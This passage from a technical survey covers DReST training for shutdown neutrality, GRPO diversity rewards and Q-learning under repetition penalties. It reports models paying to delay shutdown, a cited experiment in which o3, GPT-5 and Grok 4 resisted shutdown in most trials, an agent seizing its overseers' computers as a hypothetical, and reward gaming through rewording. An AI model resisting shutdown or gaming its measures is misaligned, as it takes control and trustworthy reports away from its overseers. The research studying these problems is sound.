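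Resisting shutdown is wasteful in the same way, because it takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. An agent that resists therefore achieves less before shutdown, whether shutdown comes early or late.

The equal-reward mixture gives the argument some support. When both lengths earn the same reward on average, an agent would lose reward by giving up coins to make one length more likely. But DReST agents never face that choice in training, so they have to generalise to it.

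The assumption that resisting shutdown uses up resources also has exceptions, and Thornley and colleagues claim only that it holds in almost all situations. An agent that took control of its overseers' computers might gain resources as well as time. It would then achieve more whether shutdown came early or late, so indifference to when shutdown came would give it no reason to hold back.

### Paying to influence shutdown

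Cullen and colleagues tested the argument by giving their language models questions in which changing the odds of early shutdown meant a lower score at either shutdown time. In one, the model has to draft a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance that shutdown comes early, in which case the draft will score 4, and a 40% chance that it comes late, in which case the draft will score 9. The model can spend some of its time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the draft will then score only 3 or 8. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5. A model that maximises its expected score would therefore change the odds, while one with no preference about when shutdown comes would not.

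| Model | Average probability of paying, before DReST | After DReST | Questions on which paying was the likelier answer, before DReST | After DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.620 | 0.297 | 59.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.418 | 0.227 | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The models had never seen questions of this kind in training, so the change is good evidence that what they learned about definite lengths affects their choices between odds. Their behaviour is still far from what the argument predicts, which is that they never pay. A model that always gives its most likely answer would almost never pay, but one that samples its answers and pays with a probability of 0.3 would pay at least once in ten independent opportunities 97% of the time.

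In the April version, the smaller model could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. On 100 questions, it did this 91% of the time when trained with the ordinary reward and 47% of the time when trained with DReST. The 47% is hard to interpret because a model that had learned to answer everything at random would score about 50%. The newer results rule out random answering, since Qwen's rate fell well below 50% and Llama's, which was already below 50%, fell further.

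The models might instead have learned to avoid requesting extra time. DReST had made them request it less often in training, and changing the odds in the main test always made a late shutdown more likely. Cullen and colleagues checked this with three further sets of 200 questions. Qwen favoured changing the odds when this improved the score at both shutdown times, was nearly indifferent when it left the score unchanged, and weakly avoided it when it lowered the score. These results match the argument's prediction. Llama was reluctant to change the odds even when this left the score unchanged or improved it, so its result in the main test may come partly from a general aversion to delaying shutdown.

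Such an aversion might make Llama safer in practice. Qwen's behaviour is closer to the theory, but Qwen tends to delay shutdown when doing so also helps it at every length, which is the exception to the assumption about costs. The main test never offered an earlier shutdown in exchange for giving something up, so it can't show whether the models would make that trade. Since the models only answered questions about imaginary tasks, their answers are weak evidence about what an agent would do if it could really interfere with its own shutdown.

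### What an agent gives up

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that indifference to length makes agents much less useful. Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying taxes whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. The agent likewise does its best for each length but ignores that it could choose a length at which it would achieve more.

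The loss is modest in the first gridworld, where an ordinary agent collects a coin worth 3 and a DReST agent averages about 2.5. In the question about the mayor's speech, a model that declines to pay gives up half a point out of 6.5. But Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because a designer could make any number of coins available only in long runs and the agent would still choose short runs half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that USEFULNESS does not measure this loss. When Thornley and colleagues call the "shutdownability tax" small, they mean that DReST agents need little extra training.

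Thorstad is right about the drawback, but it is hard to separate from the benefit. DReST is meant to prevent an agent from giving up some of its score to delay shutdown because it could achieve more in the extra time. Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, and Thorstad considers the evidence for dangerous resistance weak. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A designer who cannot rely on instructions may still want an agent with no incentive to resist.

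### More lengths, longer tasks and agents that keep track

Every gridworld in these experiments had one button, and every question offered two shutdown times. In theory, adding more lengths should make little difference, because each length's reward depends only on its own probability, but real tasks do not come with a short list of lengths. If the trainer counted every number of steps as a separate length, an agent could avoid most of the penalty by finishing a step or two earlier or later each time. The trainer would have to group similar lengths, and the mixture would then depend on the grouping, just as the mixture in fitness sharing depends on the measure of similarity.

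Long tasks are also harder to train on. The gridworld runs lasted only a few moves, and the language models determined the length of a run with a single answer. In a task with thousands of steps, many small decisions affect when the agent finishes, and a single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which of them to change. The agent would also have to repeat the whole task dozens of times from the same starting point to complete one series. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents on longer computer tasks, which could show whether the mixture still forms.

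In all these experiments, the agents could not tell one run from another. An agent with access to files or a clock might work out which run it was in, or what it had done before, and then alternate between lengths. A trainer who only counted lengths would miss this. Reading the probabilities before each choice, as Cullen and colleagues did with their language models, would reveal it if the agent had the same clues in testing as in training.

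## Diversity rewards for language models that answer in groups

Language models often give one answer far more often than others that are just as good. *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT-4o, repeatedly asked to select a country from a list, chose Japan 75% of the time. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this kind of imbalance even when every good answer earns the same reward.

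Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The model samples a group of answers to each prompt, often eight. The trainer scores each answer and subtracts the group's average score to get the answer's advantage, which determines whether the update makes that answer more or less likely. Most versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, the group average replaces the critic used in older methods, which saves memory.

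### How equally correct answers disappear

In mathematics and programming, a correct answer often scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If all eight answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the update changes nothing, whether the model found eight different solutions or repeated one eight times. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that any policy that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward, however it divides its probability among the correct answers.

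This indifference would do no harm if training left the mixture alone, but groups that contain some wrong answers change it. Suppose a model can solve a problem by method X or method Y, and a group contains three X answers, one Y answer and four wrong ones. The average score is 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5. Added up, the update pushes X three times as hard as Y. If the two methods are equally likely, the next group may well reverse this. If X is already more common, it will usually also appear more often, and the gap widens. Lochab and colleagues give the expected change in ln(p_X/p_Y) as

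ηAK(p_X − p_Y),

where η is the step size, A the advantage of a correct answer and K the size of the group. Barzdukas and colleagues proved the same tendency for plain softmax gradient when several options tie for best.

Lochab and colleagues checked this with a simple policy over 20 outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs. When they started with equal probabilities, one still came to dominate in every run, because training widened differences that arose by chance. The first output dominated in three runs, the second in one and the third in one.

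Population geneticists have a name for chance changes in the shares of equally fit types: genetic drift. In their standard example, the Wright–Fisher model, N individuals replace themselves in each generation, and every newcomer copies a parent picked at random. Let H be the probability that two individuals differ. Two newcomers have the same parent with probability 1/N, and are then identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two members of the previous generation did. The expected diversity in the next generation is therefore

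H′ = (1 − 1/N)H.

With N = 8, the population loses half its expected diversity in about five generations. With N = 100, this takes 69.

A learner changes more gradually, because it does not replace its whole policy with the latest sample. Suppose it moves a fraction a of the way from its current policy towards the mixture in a group of N correct answers. The variance of the random movement is then a² times as large, and each group multiplies expected diversity by 1 − a²/N. With a = 0.1 and N = 8, the learner loses half its expected diversity after about 550 groups. Smaller steps reduce drift even for the same total amount of learning, because ten steps of a tenth the size add a tenth as much variance as one full-sized step.

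Genetic drift has no direction, so a type's chance of taking over equals its initial share, whereas GRPO's updates favour the correct answer that is already most probable. Drift also continues until only one type is left, while GRPO stops changing the mixture once the model makes no more mistakes on a prompt. By then, some answers may be too rare to matter, since an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight.

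### Rewarding the rarer answer

A trainer can counteract this loss by lowering the score of answers that are common in the group. Suppose that eight correct answers fall into four types, and that each answer earns 1 minus its type's share of the group:

| Type | Number of answers | Reward for each | Advantage of each | Total push on the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.375 | −0.156 | −0.781 |
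| B | 2 | 0.750 | +0.219 | +0.438 |
| C | 1 | 0.875 | +0.344 | +0.344 |
| D | 0 | none | none | 0 |

The average reward is 0.531, so the update makes A less likely and B and C more likely. It doesn't directly change D's score, but D's probability rises slightly because the fall in A's score leaves more probability for every other type. If D starts at 0.1% and the step size is 0.1, it reaches about 0.103%. A group of eight includes D only about once in 125 attempts, and D must appear before it can receive its high reward. The model may therefore need deliberate exploration to recover an answer it has almost stopped giving, much as Kamil and Bond had to add more of the rarest moths to their population.

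Anschel and colleagues use nearly this reward in Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO). If a prompt has L valid answers, a valid answer earns

1 − (f − 1/L),

where f is its share of the valid answers in the group. An invalid answer earns −1. Only the identical item counts as a repetition. Even an item that makes up all the valid answers earns 1/L, so invalid answers always earn less and training drives them out. The valid items have the same base value, so they earn equal rewards only when the model chooses them equally often.

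Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method of Lochab and colleagues, aims for the same even mixture among all correct answers. It maximises

ln Z − τ KL(u‖q),

where Z is the total probability of a correct answer, q is the model's present division of that probability, u is an even division, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The even mixture is the only optimum for any positive τ. In practice, the trainer takes the total advantage that GRPO would give the n correct answers in a group and divides it unevenly. Answer i receives the share

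w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ(1/π_i)/(1/π_1 + … + 1/π_n),

where π_i is the model's probability of writing that answer. Wrong answers keep their usual advantages.

Under this formula, UCPO has nothing to redistribute when every answer in a group is correct, as in the example above, because the total advantage is zero. Since π_i is the probability of an exact text, a method of proof that the model can word in a thousand ways counts as a thousand answers, so an even mixture of texts may be a very uneven mixture of methods.

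Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, compare meanings instead. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the similarity of two vectors, between 0 and 1, measures how much the answers repeat each other. Let m_i be the average similarity of answer i to the rest of its group. The diversity D of the group is the average of −ln(1 + m_i), and each answer receives the bonus

s_i = D(whole group) − D(group without answer i).

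The trainer adds λs_i to the answer's advantage. If answers of the same type have a similarity of 1 and answers of different types have a similarity of 0, the bonuses in the example are −0.040 for A, 0.049 for B and 0.093 for C. Equally good and completely distinct types again end up equally common. When some types resemble each other, the mixture depends on the similarities, as under the similarity penalties described earlier.

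SetPO also gives its bonus to wrong answers. This need not make wrong answers common, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which puts each correct answer about 2 points or more above each wrong one. The bonuses in the example differ by at most 0.13, so λ would have to be about 15 to close a 2-point gap. But when all the answers are wrong, only the bonus distinguishes them, and the update favours the unusual ones. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) presents this as an advantage of diversity rewards, since the model otherwise learns nothing from a group with identical scores.

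*DRA-GRPO* (2025) also penalises answers whose meaning overlaps with the rest of the group, but it adjusts the reward before GRPO calculates the advantages. It justifies the adjustment as a form of inverse propensity scoring, which divides a reward by the probability of the choice that earned it. An exact version would give the v/p reward of fitness sharing, under which equally good answers become equally common. For instance, if a trainer divided each score by 1 plus the answer's total similarity to the others, A, B and C in the example would earn 0.2, 0.5 and 1. A wrong answer that scores 0 would still earn 0, however unusual it was.

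### How the group average weakens the penalty

A repetition penalty makes each answer's score depend on the rest of its group, which interferes with GRPO's use of the group average. An answer that duplicates others lowers their scores as well as its own. This lowers the average that the trainer subtracts, so part of the penalty cancels out. In a group of two, matching answers lose the same amount, so the difference between their scores stays the same and the penalty has no effect.

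Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out which mixtures result. Suppose an answer loses c times the share of the other answers that match it. As with DReST, credit for an answer's own reward alone leads to the equal-reward mixture, and credit for its effect on the other rewards as well leads to the total-return maximum, as if c were doubled. GRPO reaches neither. In groups of K, it behaves as if the penalty were only

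c(K − 2)/(K − 1).

To test this, Gao and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with c = 1. The theory predicts these mixtures:

| Credit for each answer | Group size | Predicted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 87.5%, 12.5%, 0%, 0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 79%, 21%, 0%, 0% |
| Own reward only | Any | 75%, 25%, 0%, 0% |
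| Effect on the whole group | Any | 54%, 29%, 14%, 4% |

The trained policies closely matched the equations' predictions. The largest error, summed over the four options, was 0.016. This is the most direct evidence so far that the equations predict the behaviour of a large neural network, although the task was only to pick a letter.

The weakening doesn't prevent GAPO from reaching its target, because any positive penalty makes equally valuable items equally common. SetPO avoids the problem by crediting each answer with its effect on the group's diversity. DReST largely avoids it too, since most of the choices it counts come from earlier groups. The weakening does produce the wrong mixture when answers differ in quality, or when the designer wants an uneven split.

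Public opinion is an example of the second case. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions as a random adult from a given country would. The reward for each answer was twice its share in the real survey, minus the fraction of the other answers in the group that matched it. The real distribution maximises total return under this reward, but the equal-reward mixture gives too much weight to the most common answers. If the real shares are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, the equal-reward mixture is about 63%, 33%, 3% and 0%.

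The model's squared error on new questions was 0.197 before training. GRPO raised it to 0.491 with groups of two and lowered it only to 0.179 with groups of eight. Gao and colleagues' method, Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with its effect on the group's average reward, reduced the error to about 0.08 with either group size.

Quality and diversity conflict more directly in open-ended writing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced DARLING, which combines a quality score with a measure of how much an answer differs from the others. Gao and colleagues tested a reward of this kind, q(1 + λd), where q is quality and d is the average distance from the rest of the group. In a group of two, GRPO gives the first answer the advantage

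½(q_1 − q_2)(1 + λd).

Two different answers of equal quality get an advantage of zero, just as two identical answers do. When their quality differs, the distance between them only magnifies that difference, so a larger diversity weight can make the model less diverse.

The experiment confirmed this. Gao and colleagues counted the distinct answers among ten samples for each of 400 prompts. The average was 4.33 before training, 2.65 after GRPO with groups of two and 4.56 after Team-GRPO. When asked for a random prime below 50, the GRPO model gave 23 in seven of ten samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises against groups of two and recommends eight as the default. With groups of eight, GRPO still reduced the average to 3.51, compared with 4.55 for Team-GRPO. Team-GRPO's extra variety came with lower quality in single answers, which scored 8.70 compared with 9.07 for GRPO,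 though both scores were above the original model's 7.58.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation could also make training less stable near an even mixture. If eight correct answers are split 3, 2, 2 and 1 among the four types, the rarest type's advantage is 0.156, less than half of C's 0.344 in the earlier example. After the division, the two advantages are 1.89 and 1.68, so the push toward the rarest type does not weaken as the mixture becomes more even. Tournament selection made fitness sharing fluctuate for a similar reason. But Gao and colleagues found that models trained with this division, in groups of four and eight, settled within 0.01 per option of the calculated mixture.

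### Accuracy and variety after training

Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with GAPO on lists of 4 to 12 items and tested them on lists from new categories. The trained models chose almost evenly among the items. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence from an even split, which is zero for a perfect match, was below 0.1. It was above 0.3 for all the other models tested, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

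The habit also carried over to questions without a list. In 500 answers to prompts such as "name one city", the 32-billion-parameter model gave an average of 147 different answers, up from 24. This is less surprising in a neural network, whose answers share parameters, than it would be on Machado's account of pigeons.

The effect on accuracy was small and mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict marking but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under more flexible marking. This suggests the model changed how it presented answers more than how well it calculated. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 65.6%. Each test used only about 200 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

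SetPO improved accuracy more clearly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered an average of 47.2% of questions correctly on one attempt across six mathematics benchmarks after GRPO, and 52.8% after GRPO with SetPO's bonus. On MATH500, the figures were 73.5% and 80.8%. The bonus helped less with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, raising its average from 51.7% to 53.8%. A repetition penalty can therefore help even a user who wants only one answer, probably because a model that keeps using several methods during training has more chances to find a good one.

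### Variety on the surface

A model could earn a diversity reward by rewording one answer instead of finding another. In Anschel and colleagues' examples, a model asked ten times for a joke before GAPO training told the same one about atoms every time. After training, it told five different jokes, but half its answers were still the one about atoms, some with a new greeting or different punctuation. A program that compared exact texts would count several of these as distinct and overstate the answers' diversity. However, the model had not learned these variations to earn reward, since GAPO had trained it only to pick items from lists.

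Designers have tried to prevent such gaming in several ways. DARLING uses a trained classifier meant to ignore differences in wording. Li and colleagues designed SetPO to compare whole answers, partly because an entropy bonus summed over tokens (the pieces of words a model writes one at a time) favours long answers, whether or not they contain new ideas.

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models for role-play with a bonus that gives 1 to the answer farthest from the centre of its subgroup and 0 to the nearest, whatever the actual distances. In a subgroup of near-copies, a trivial rewording could therefore earn the full bonus, so they switch the bonus off when the distances are too similar. Their method produced 30% more clusters of meaning than GRPO.

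The best check is a measure not used in training. Gao and colleagues rewarded distance between embeddings, then had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, group the answers by content. With groups of two, Team-GRPO gave 4.36 distinct answers per prompt, GRPO gave 2.27 and the original model gave 4.09, so most of Team-GRPO's advantage over GRPO was real variety. None of these experiments showed a model deliberately exploiting its diversity measure, but none trained a model for very long against one measure.

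In mathematics, a good test of diversity is how many problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, because rewording a failed solution does not make it correct. Pass@64 is the percentage of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, and Pass@1 is the percentage solved on a single attempt.

### Doing without a repetition penalty

Critics of repetition penalties can point to simpler tools. A trainer can add an entropy bonus, penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, or reward a group for its best answer. Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with several such methods on three models, using the same 10,000 training problems. The results are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, with Pass@1 first and Pass@64 second:

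| Method | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| Entropy bonus | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 |
| Entropy-based advantage | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 / 74.0 | 48.8 / 81.7 | 31.6 / 70.3 |
| Pass@K training | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

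UCPO has the highest Pass@64 on all three models, 3.5 to 4.8 points above GRPO, but it leads the best alternative by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Two of the five benchmarks have just 30 problems each, so solving one more problem in either would raise the average by 0.7 points. On the smallest model, UCPO also lost 2 points of Pass@1.

UCPO's advantage is clearer in the variety of correct solutions. Lochab and colleagues measured what fraction of the equations in a correct solution did not appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.215 for UCPO, 0.182 for GRPO, 0.181 for the entropy-based advantage and 0.154 for the entropy bonus. Rewriting an equation could raise this score, but UCPO's higher score and higher Pass@64 together suggest that it preserved more real alternatives.

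An entropy bonus has a basic weakness here, because it also rewards variety among wrong answers. Even a small bonus leaves wrong answers with some probability, although Lochab and colleagues state that a small enough one leaves them with none. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, each wrong answer has e^(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one, where τ is the strength of the bonus. In their model with 17 wrong outputs and three correct ones, a τ of 0.1 would leave the wrong outputs with less than 0.03% in total. But a language model can write far more wrong texts than correct ones, so their combined probability may be large unless τ is tiny. Lochab and colleagues tried four strengths of the bonus on the smallest model, and none improved Pass@64 on every benchmark.

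The case for a reference model is stronger if the designer only wants to preserve existing variety. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the best policy keeps equally correct answers in the proportions they had in the reference model, which counteracts drift. It also keeps the reference model's biases, so a model that started with a 75% preference for Japan would still have it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this penalty the primary source of diversity in GRPO, but insufficient on its own. The comparison above does not show how well the penalty works, because Lochab and colleagues trained without it. KL-Cov, the closest method they tested, restricts changes only where high probability and high advantage tend to coincide.

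Training on the best of k answers rewards the group if at least one answer is correct. For a single prompt, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − Z)^k, where Z is the total probability of a correct answer. Because this depends only on Z, the reward, like GRPO's, does not favour one correct answer over another. It can still raise Pass@64 because it gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves, but it lowered Pass@1 by about 5 to 7 points in Lochab and colleagues' experiment.

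## Q-learning and other value-based learners

GRPO and REINFORCE adjust an agent's choice probabilities directly, so they can bring the agent to rest at any mixture. A value-based learner works differently. It keeps an estimate of the reward from each option, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into choices. With two options, the estimates are Q_A and Q_B. After the agent chooses A and receives a reward r, Q-learning changes the estimate to

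Q_A + α(r − Q_A),

where α is the step size. In a task with several steps, r also includes the estimated value of the situation that the choice leads to. The simplest rule for choosing is the greedy one, which always picks the option with the higher estimate.

Suppose that A and B are each worth 1, and that the trainer subtracts 0.8 times the option's recent share of choices. The trainer tracks this share with a running average in which each new choice has a weight of 10%. The agent starts with a recent share of one half for each option, estimates of 0.65 for A and 0.60 for B, and α = 0.2. Some of its first choices are:

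| Choice | Option | Recent share of A beforehand | Reward | Q_A afterwards | Q_B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 50% | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| 4 | A | 64% | 0.492 | 0.582 | 0.600 |
| 5 | B | 67% | 0.738 | 0.582 | 0.628 |
| 8 | B | 49% | 0.592 | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| 11 | B | 36% | 0.486 | 0.582 | 0.573 |
| 12 | A | 32% | 0.743 | 0.614 | 0.573 |

The agent chooses A four times, and each choice lowers the reward for the next. Once Q_A falls below 0.60, the agent switches to B, whose reward is high because B has become rare. After seven choices of B, Q_B has fallen below Q_A and the agent switches back to A.

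The agent never stops switching between the two options. Its first six runs of the same choice are 4, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 9 choices long. The runs lengthen because the agent updates only the estimate for the option it is choosing, and that estimate must fall below the old estimate for the other option before the agent switches again. Occasional random choices would keep both estimates more up to date.

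After 42 choices, the agent has chosen A 45% of the time, but each choice was certain before it was made. A smaller step size would make the estimates change more slowly, but each choice would still be certain. Many Q-learners use an ε-greedy rule, which picks another option with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.05, the probability of choosing A is 95% at some moments and 5% at others.

### Average behaviour and the final policy

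Switching may be good enough if only the average matters, as when a program has to spread its work over two servers. But trainers usually deploy the policy they have when training ends. In the example, the agent would always choose B if training ended after the eighth choice, and always A if it ended after the twelfth.

Under DReST, such an agent would have a NEUTRALITY of zero and a preference for one length, which is what the reward is meant to prevent. A designer could easily miss this, because the agent's NEUTRALITY would be 0.99 bits if calculated from all 42 choices.

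Garrido-Merchán gives a similar example from game theory. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each player chooses the best reply to how often the other has shown heads and tails so far. After 20,000 rounds, both have shown heads 50.25% of the time, very close to the equilibrium of one half. But each player's next move is always deterministic, so an opponent who knew the current policy could win every time.

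One remedy is to train a second network to imitate the agent's past choices and deploy that network instead. Heinrich and Silver used this method in 2016 to learn games through self-play. It could also produce a mixed policy from a Q-learner that switches between choices, if the average of those choices is the mixture the designer wants.

### Ratifiable policies

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners whose reward depends on their policy as well as on the option they choose. Such environments are named after Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second, transparent one. In the paper's version, an agent that takes one box with probability p receives an average reward of 10p when it takes one box and 5 + 10p when it takes both.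 Taking both therefore gives 5 more on average, whatever the value of p. But an agent that always takes one box receives an average of 10, compared with 5 for an agent that always takes both.

A policy is ratifiable if every option it uses has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Under a repetition penalty, the equal-reward mixture is ratifiable as long as no unused option would earn more.

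Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable. The proof assumes that the agent's choices become greedy over time and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If the agent kept choosing an option with a lower reward, its estimates would eventually show this, and it would stop choosing that option. If the agent stops exploring too early, the theorem guarantees only that the options in use earn equal rewards. For example, the agent could always choose A and never find out that B has become better.

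At least one ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and outcomes change continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to stay at one. Death in Damascus, one of Bell and colleagues' examples, is a repetition penalty. An agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death chooses between them with the same probabilities as the agent. The agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward for choosing a city is 10 − 10p, where p is the agent's probability of choosing it. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 is the only ratifiable policy and also earns the most. An ε-greedy agent can never settle on this policy, because it always chooses one city with probability ε and the other with probability 1 − ε.

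The agent's average behaviour may not match the equal-reward mixture either. According to another of the theorems, if exploration fades and the long-run shares settle, every option with a positive share must earn the same reward when the agent always chooses it. If A is worth 1, B is worth 0.6 and the penalty is 0.8 times the current probability, always choosing A earns 0.2 and always choosing B earns −0.2. The shares therefore cannot settle at the equal-reward mixture of 75% A and 25% B. A further theorem rules out settling on B, so if the shares settle at all, A's share must be 100%.

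This happens because B gives a high reward only while the agent is mostly choosing A. An exploratory choice of B then gives a reward of 0.6, which raises B's estimate above A's estimate of about 0.2. The agent switches to B and receives −0.2 each time until B's estimate has fallen again. On average, one greedy choice of B cancels the effect of one exploratory choice of B, and exploratory choices become ever rarer. If the agent instead keeps exploring 5% of the time, the two estimates are equal when it chooses A about 91% of the time.

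These figures apply when the penalty depends on the agent's current probabilities. If the trainer instead counts choices over a long window, the rewards hardly change during one run of As or Bs, and the average stays near 75% as long as the agent explores enough to keep both estimates up to date. So a network trained to imitate past choices could learn very different mixtures from two penalties that look almost the same.

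A softmax learner is more likely to settle. It chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and a temperature close to zero makes it nearly greedy. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The expected reward is then 10 − 5p for Aleppo, where p is the probability of going there, and 10p for Damascus. The ratifiable mixture chooses Aleppo with probability two thirds, and it also has the highest expected reward of any mixture.

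The temperature was lowered during training at many different rates, with at least 20,000 runs at each rate. A run counted as a success if the agent's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 choices. The correct estimate at the mixture is 6.67, while an agent that always went to Aleppo would have an estimate of 5. The agents reliably reached the mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough. If it falls too fast, an agent can stop visiting Damascus before its estimates are accurate.

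Slow cooling does not help in every environment. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three options whose only ratifiable policy is the even mixture, and proved that slowly cooled softmax learners almost surely never settle. Near that mixture, each option's reward rises steeply as the agent chooses it more often, so the problem does not penalise repetition. They also tried a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. Five softmax learners kept moving between the options, and five ε-greedy learners stayed with each option for longer and longer before switching. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner can settle in this game.

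A learner could avoid the limits of ratifiability by estimating what whole policies earn. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that considers a set of possible environments and picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. It finds the best policy in Newcomb's problem, while the conventional agents they tested do worse. Under a repetition penalty on options of unequal value, an agent that evaluates whole policies should move towards the policy with the highest total return rather than the equal-reward mixture, so it would not suit a designer who set the penalty to produce equal rewards.

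### When softmax Q-learning stays at the mixture

Even without cooling, a softmax learner can overshoot. Suppose that A and B have equal values, that an option chosen with probability p earns v − cp, and that the agent updates both estimates at every step. Write D for the gap Q_A − Q_B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, the rewards differ by c(1 − 2p), so the gap after one update is

(1 − α)D + αc(1 − 2p).

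When D is small, p is approximately 1/2 + D/(4τ), and the new gap is approximately

[1 − α(1 + c/(2τ))]D.

The gap shrinks if the number in square brackets lies between −1 and 1. It is always below 1, so the even mixture is stable when

α(1 + c/(2τ)) < 2.

A large step, a strong penalty and a low temperature all make overshooting more likely. With c = 0.8 and τ = 0.05, the condition is 9α < 2, so α must be below 0.22. If α = 0.1, an agent that starts by choosing A 90% of the time moves to 67%, 52% and then 50.2%. If α = 0.3, an agent that starts at 52% moves to 47%, 56%, 40%, 66%, 26%, 83%, 11% and 91%, and then keeps alternating between about 9% and 91%. It chooses A half the time on average, but its NEUTRALITY at any moment is only 0.44 bits.

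Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, analysed the same equation as a model of drivers choosing between two roads. They proved that whenever the mixture attracts nearby policies, it attracts every policy that uses both options. When the options have equal values and the temperature is low enough for the given step size and penalty, almost every starting point instead leads to a cycle between two policies, of which greedy switching is the extreme case.

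An ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the option it has chosen. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) justifies treating all the estimates as changing together on the grounds that agents make many choices between policy changes. But making more choices between policy changes also moves each estimate further. Suppose the agent keeps an even policy for 20 choices, about ten of each option, and updates its estimates with α = 0.1 after every choice. Each estimate then moves 65% of the way to the current reward before the policy changes, far above the limit of 22%. Collecting more data before each policy change normally makes training steadier, but here it can start an oscillation.

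If the values differ, softmax Q-learning does not stop at the equal-reward mixture. It stops where the gap between the estimates equals the gap between the rewards, so that

τ ln(p/(1 − p)) = v_A − v_B + c(1 − 2p).

The right-hand side is zero at the equal-reward mixture, but the left-hand side is zero only at an even split. Bielawski and colleagues proved that the resting point lies between the two. In the opening example, with values of 1 and 0.6 and c = 0.8, the equal-reward mixture is 75%. The resting point comes closer to it as the temperature falls, but the largest stable step size falls too:

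| Temperature τ | Share of A at the resting point | Largest stable α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | Any up to 1 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 72% | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 74% | 0.06 |

A trainer who wants an accurate mixture therefore has to accept slow learning. If the step size stays fixed while the temperature keeps falling, the mixture eventually becomes unstable whatever the values are.

### Frequency-adjusted Q-learning

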